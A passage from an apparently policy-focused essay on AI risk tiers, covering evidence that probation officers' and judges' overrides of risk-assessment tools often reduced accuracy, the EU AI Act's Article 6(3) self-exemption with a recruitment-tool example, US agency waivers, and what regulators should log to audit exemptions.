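The harm needs a definition that people can apply without knowing the tier. For example, a workplace could count as harmed if the software's errors or unfair rankings cost any worker at least a tenth of a month's expected pay. Investigators would search payroll records and survey workers with equal effort in both tiers. They would also record each workplace's safeguards, to allow for the treatment problem. The people judging each case would not know which kind of scheduler the workplace used.

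Follow-up would begin when a workplace starts using the product and end when the first harm occurs, the workplace stops using the product or the study closes. Analysts must allow for differences in the length of follow-up. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* reports lower recall rates for devices cleared from 2020 to 2023, but warns that part of the decline may be because their faults have had less time to appear. If a provider changed its model, the assessors would classify the new version and start a new follow-up period.

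The number of workplaces depends on how common the harm is. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a standard approximation is

workplaces per tier = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the yearly rates of harm in the two tiers. If they are 2% and 0.5%, the study needs about 860 workplaces in each tier. However, workplaces with the same product share its flaws. If each product has 20 workplaces in the study and the correlation in harm between them is 0.05, the study needs about 1,670 workplaces in each tier, or 84 products. The inspectorate could then expect about 33 harmed workplaces in the high tier and 8 in the low tier.

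That study would be large but feasible. If both rates were ten times lower, it would need about 8,700 workplaces per tier, even before correcting for shared products. This design can therefore test tiers against fairly common harms such as lost pay, but not against rare disasters.

The inspectorate should also collect the kinds of information that predicted harm in other fields, such as whether anyone has tested the product with real users and how often the provider has changed it. If those facts predict lost pay better than the tier does, regulators could use them to decide which schedulers to inspect first.

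Finally, the inspectorate should announce in advance what result would count against the tier. It might, for instance, require the high tier's rate of harm to be at least twice the low tier's. Otherwise, supporters of the scheme could call any difference a success while critics dismissed it as too small.

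## Studies of overrides and exemptions

People often use their authority to change the tier that a rule or tool assigns. Probation officers and judges have done this for decades, and researchers have checked many of their decisions against later arrests. The EU AI Act will let providers take some of their own products out of the high-risk tier, and US agencies can already do something similar with the AI they use.

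### Probation officers' overrides

US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which uses 15 items on matters such as criminal history, employment and drug use to assign people a score from 0 to 18 and one of four risk levels. An officer who disagrees with the level can change it if a supervisor approves. Under judicial policy, overrides should be fairly rare. The policy lists some groups they are meant for, including people convicted of sexual offences and people with severe mental illness, and officers must justify any other override in writing.

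Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016), in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, looked at 58,524 first assessments. Officers overrode 9.4% of them, and only about 2% of the overrides lowered the risk level. The table shows the share of people rearrested within a year.

| Level from the tool | No override | Raised to low/moderate | Raised to moderate | Raised to high |
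|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | – | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | – | – | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | – | – | – |

People with the same original risk level had nearly the same arrest rate whether or not an officer had raised that level. The rate was 4.2% for people whom officers moved from low to high, compared with 32% for people whom the tool itself rated high.

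The overrides also left little difference in arrest rates between the top and moderate levels. They increased the number of people in the top level from about 3,400 to about 6,700, and its arrest rate fell from 32% to about 22%. The moderate level's rate after the overrides was about 20%.

The treatment problem could explain some of this. Officers had about three contacts a month with people they had moved from low to high, compared with one for people they left at low, and the extra supervision may have prevented some arrests. But it would have had to prevent 87% of arrests to bring a true risk of 32% down to 4.2%. People the tool rated high had just as many contacts, and their arrest rate was still 32%. Supervision could more easily hide a small difference, such as a true risk of 6% instead of 4% among the people officers moved up.

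Officers may also make many overrides because of how serious an offence would be, rather than how likely it is. They changed the level of 77% of people convicted of sexual offences, because policy recommends starting them at the highest level during a fuller assessment. However, arrests for violent offences, which include rape, show the same pattern as other arrests. The rate was 0.6% both for people rated low and for those whom officers had moved from low to high.

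The officers' written reasons help explain why their changes added so little. They cited drug or alcohol problems in 35% of discretionary overrides and a substantial criminal history in 11%. The PCRA already includes both, so these officers counted them twice. Others cited electronic monitoring (13%) or unpaid financial penalties (10%), which make more work for an officer but aren't obvious signs of danger.

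Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, repeated the exercise with 259,571 people. Officers overrode 10.6% of the risk levels, and the final levels predicted arrests less well than the original ones. Nearly all the overrides raised the person's level, yet 15.0% of the people with overrides had a new arrest within two years, compared with 18.9% of the whole sample.

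### Results from other tools

The best-known earlier study, *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012), tested the LS/CMI, a general tool for assessing offenders' risks and needs, in Ontario. For people convicted of sexual offences, the tool had an AUC of 0.77 for any reoffending and 0.74 for both violent and sexual reoffending. According to a review by Cohen and colleagues, staff overrode the risk level for 35.1% of these people and 15.1% of other offenders. Across both groups, they raised 14.9% of levels and lowered 1.6%.

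These overrides reduced the tool's accuracy, particularly for people convicted of sexual offences, whose risk levels staff raised too far. Wormith and colleagues also found that staff used characteristics unrelated to risk.

The most recent synthesis, *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025), covers 21 studies of eight tools. Among people whose level an assessor had changed, the AUC was 0.674 before the override and 0.593 after it, so the tools lost almost half their advantage over guessing. The loss across everyone assessed is smaller, because most people keep their original level. In an Ohio study of 11,008 young people, for example, staff overrode only 7% of levels, and the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant. But overrides significantly worsened prediction for 650 people released from Minnesota prisons in 2012 after sexual offences, as Rocque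 reports in *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism*.

Most of this evidence concerns upward changes, so it is an uncertain guide to exemptions that lower a tier. One Canadian study in the review by Cohen and colleagues is more relevant, because 144 of its 237 overrides lowered the level. Accuracy also fell in that study. The federal study from 2016 provides little evidence on downward changes, since only 20 people moved from moderate to low/moderate. Two of them had a new arrest, which fits their new level but could easily be due to chance.

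Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, reach a more favourable conclusion about overrides. They studied 8,352 parolees in Georgia whose scores were near a cut-off between supervision levels. Officers chose a higher level than the algorithm recommended for 1,254 of them and a lower one for 941, so downward changes were much more common than in the federal system. Using what they describe as random assignment of officers to parolees, they found that upward overrides reduced reoffending and downward ones had no significant effect.

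The first result may reflect the effect of supervision more than officers' judgement. If closer supervision reduces offending by anyone near a cut-off, upward overrides will appear to work even when officers choose people at random. The second result suggests that officers could lower some levels with little effect on crime, although the study could have missed a small increase. One of the two authors worked for the department that supervised the parolees.

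### Judges who depart from the recommendation

Kentucky tried to make judges more lenient by attaching a default to its pretrial risk scores. A 2011 law made release without money bail the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk, but judges could override it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge followed the default for only 37% of these defendants. Some judges followed it for more than 70% and others for almost none. The share of these defendants released before trial, with or without money bail, rose from 63% to 67%, whereas full compliance would have raised it to 100%. Within a couple of years, the share had fallen below 63%.

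Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges' incentives are part of the reason. Voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime, but seldom notice when a judge detains someone harmless. The tools still influence judges, however. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without recommendations, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Her explanation is that a recommendation changes how risky a decision is for the judge, perhaps because the judge can point to it if the decision turns out badly.

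The Kentucky figures can't show whether the judges were wrong to depart from the default. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this in a large mid-Atlantic US city. A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one merely by releasing fewer people, so the study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, for example, the researchers compared the misconduct of those 80, such as missing a court date or committing a new crime, with the misconduct they would expect from the 80 whom the algorithm scored as safest. The judge had detained some of the algorithm's 80, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, the researchers could estimate these missing outcomes from similar defendants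 whom more lenient judges had released.

According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research, judges overrode 12% of an algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher on average than under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%, and the judges' harshness doesn't explain this.

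The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so a court couldn't have identified them by counting overrides. They seem to have done better because of how they used facts that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

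The less accurate judges also overreacted to news. After they heard a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other people fell by up to about 12 points. The better judges' release rate did not drop in this way. More public scrutiny is unlikely to fix this. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before a competitive election, judges who faced one were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct.

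### When an override is likely to help

The best argument for overrides is that a tool's score reflects only the factors its designers included. A man who has told his cellmate that he plans to kill his former wife is dangerous, even if his score is low. Someone who scored high but is now paralysed probably isn't dangerous. Such facts are too rare to be weighted reliably from any dataset. The law can also require an override, for example when a court orders weekly reporting for someone the tool rates low.

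Errors in the inputs are another good reason to reject a result. But if a score includes someone else's conviction, the officer should correct the entry and recalculate the score rather than override it. If the agency records the correction as an override, it won't be able to tell whether the data or the scoring rule was wrong.

The evidence supports overrides based on a specific fact that the tool leaves out, that is strongly connected to the harm, and that a second person can check. It gives little support to overrides based on a general feeling that a case is worse than it looks, or on facts the score already includes. Requiring a supervisor's approval is not enough, since the federal system required it for every override.

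Agencies could also give more discretion to people with good records, as the results for the best judges suggest, but identifying them takes a lot of data. By the usual sample-size formula, a court would need outcomes for about 1,800 released defendants to detect that one judge was 2.4 percentage points worse than a known benchmark of 16%. No official who classifies AI systems is likely to decide that many cases, so regulators will have to evaluate types of reasons rather than individual decision-makers.

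### The Article 6(3) exemption

The exemption in Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act covers only the uses listed in Annex III. A system that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, doesn't qualify. The rules for Annex III uses don't apply yet, so there are no exempted systems to study.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a provider should check for profiling first. The Act uses the definition in EU data-protection law, where profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Many hiring, credit and policing tools therefore cannot be exempted.

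If there is no profiling, the provider checks whether the system is intended to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured text into structured data or finding duplicate applications
- improve the result of something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; for example, it may check whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading
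- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing, searching or translating files

The examples are based on the Act's Recital 53. The exemption also has a general test: the system must not pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. Under Article 6(3), the exemption applies where "any" of the four conditions is met, which suggests that one is enough. A cautious provider would still show that the system passes the general test, because a procedural task can go badly wrong.

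The provider must write down its assessment before it puts the system on the market, and give the document to a national authority on request. It must also register itself and the system in the EU database. Under the 2024 Act, the provider had to enter details including the intended purpose, the condition it relied on and a short summary of its reasons. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form. An authority that doubts the provider's assessment can evaluate the system and order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements, and a provider that misclassified the system to avoid those requirements can be fined.

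Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can't make a system meet these conditions by splitting off a "procedural" module or adding a human reviewer. But whether a system materially influences a decision depends partly on how the reviewer uses its output.

### A recruitment tool with two defensible answers

A hypothetical tool reads CVs and copies each applicant's jobs, dates, qualifications and languages into a standard form. It also adds up the applicant's years of management experience, but it gives no scores and rejects nobody. The tool is a listed use because Annex III includes software that analyses and filters job applications.

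One provider decides that the tool is exempt. The tool reports what applicants wrote, and the Act gives turning free text into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. The provider considers adding up dates to be arithmetic, not an evaluation of the applicant. A recruiter still reads the forms and decides whom to interview.

A second provider has built the same tool and decides that it is high-risk. To count management experience, the software has to classify jobs such as "shift lead at a bakery" as management or not. The second provider considers this an automated evaluation of a person's working life and therefore profiling, which rules out the exemption. It also suspects that the tool materially influences decisions. A recruiter with 400 applications will probably filter them by years of experience, and if the software undercounts that experience for 3% of applicants,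 12 people may lose an interview.

The first provider could reply that the customer chose to use the filter. The second could answer that showing customers a column of numbers encourages them to filter. Neither provider has been careless. They disagree about what counts as evaluation, so more facts about the software would not settle the matter. The Commission could settle it by publishing an example. Alternatively, the first provider could make its case for the exemption much stronger by removing the experience count.

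### Waivers in US agencies

US agencies have two ways to reduce the duties on an AI use that OMB, the White House budget office, presumes to be high-impact. One is to decide that the use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact, which takes it out of the high tier. This is the closer of the two to Article 6(3).

The other way is for an agency's chief AI officer to waive one or more required safeguards for a particular system. This requires a written assessment showing that the safeguard would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The system keeps its high-impact label, which is better for later studies of the tier because the record still shows where the system belonged and which safeguard it lacked.

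In 2025, agencies decided that 110 presumed high-impact uses didn't meet the definition. That was at least about 20% of the uses covered by the presumption, and more if any of the 445 uses they labelled high-impact fell outside the presumed categories. By contrast, federal probation officers lowered about 0.2% of the risk levels in the 2016 study.

The two figures measure different things. The PCRA estimates each person's risk from 15 facts, while OMB's presumption covers whole categories of use, and OMB expects agencies to rebut it in some cases. A higher rate of downward changes is reasonable when the presumption is so broad. An agency also has less to gain from such a change than a company with a product to sell.

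### Who benefits from the change

Forensic overrides mostly raise the level, while these AI exemptions can only lower duties. The difference is probably partly due to who bears the consequences of a mistake. An officer who lowers a level may be blamed if the person commits a serious crime, whereas raising it means a few extra appointments for the agency. A provider that keeps its product out of the high tier immediately saves compliance costs, and other people bear most of the harm if that decision is wrong.

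This pattern has exceptions. The bail judges overrode most recommendations to detain, and AI companies have put some of their own models in higher tiers as a precaution. The pattern is still a good reason to worry about exemptions that providers grant themselves. Errors under Article 6(3) would leave dangerous systems without safeguards, whereas the forensic errors mostly led to needless supervision. A provider could also use what Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking" to justify the lower tier.

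Defenders of the exemption can argue that a broad list needs exceptions. Martin Ebers complained that the Act's high-risk tier covers harmless tools such as software that finds duplicates, and the exemption covers such tools in almost the same words. Without it, legislators would have to either impose the full duties on these tools or write a narrower list, which could miss dangerous products nobody had thought of.

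The reply justifies having an exemption, but not leaving the decision unchecked. Authorities can ask for providers' assessments but will probably have time to read only some of them. If they look only at products that have drawn complaints, they will learn little about the rest.

### What a regulator would need to log

The federal probation studies were possible because the agency kept both the original and final levels. A regulator that stored only the final tier of each AI system could not test its overrides. The table shows a minimum record, using the recruitment tool as an example.

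| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Original tier | High-risk: analyses job applications |
| Final tier | Not high-risk, under Article 6(3) |
| Reason | Narrow procedural task; provider says there is no profiling |
| Decider | The provider's compliance manager |
| Outcome | After 12 months: 40 customers, 90,000 applications, 310 confirmed errors, 6 lost interviews |

The log should also give the date, the software version and any safeguards that the provider kept voluntarily. It should record reasons in fixed categories as well as free text. Researchers had to use text-mining software to find that 45% of the 3,121 federal overrides that officers had filed as discretionary rested on grounds already listed in the policy. The log should also show whether the person who made the decision works for the provider, a consultant or the authority, so that the regulator can look for an allegiance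 effect.

Data on outcomes will be the hardest to collect, because providers of exempted systems have no duty to report serious incidents. A regulator could require a short yearly report from a random sample of these providers, or survey their customers.

With those data, it could compare exempted systems with similar products that were never on the list and with listed products that stayed in the high tier. If exempted systems cause about as much harm as the unlisted ones, the exemptions are probably sound. The treatment problem complicates the comparison with the high tier. An exempted system that causes as much harm as a high-tier one may have been less dangerous to begin with, because the high tier's requirements may have reduced the other system's harm. The bias was in the opposite direction in the probation studies, because the people whom officers moved up received the extra supervision.

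A regulator can check providers' reasons for claiming exemptions before any harm occurs. Suppose 300 providers register exemptions, and independent assessors re-examine 60 of them chosen at random without seeing the provider's conclusion. If they find no mistakes, the 3/n rule puts the error rate below about 5%, or 15 of the 300 systems. If they reject 12 of the 60, the best estimate is that 60 of the 300 exemptions are wrong, and the recorded reasons will show which of the four conditions providers most often misread.
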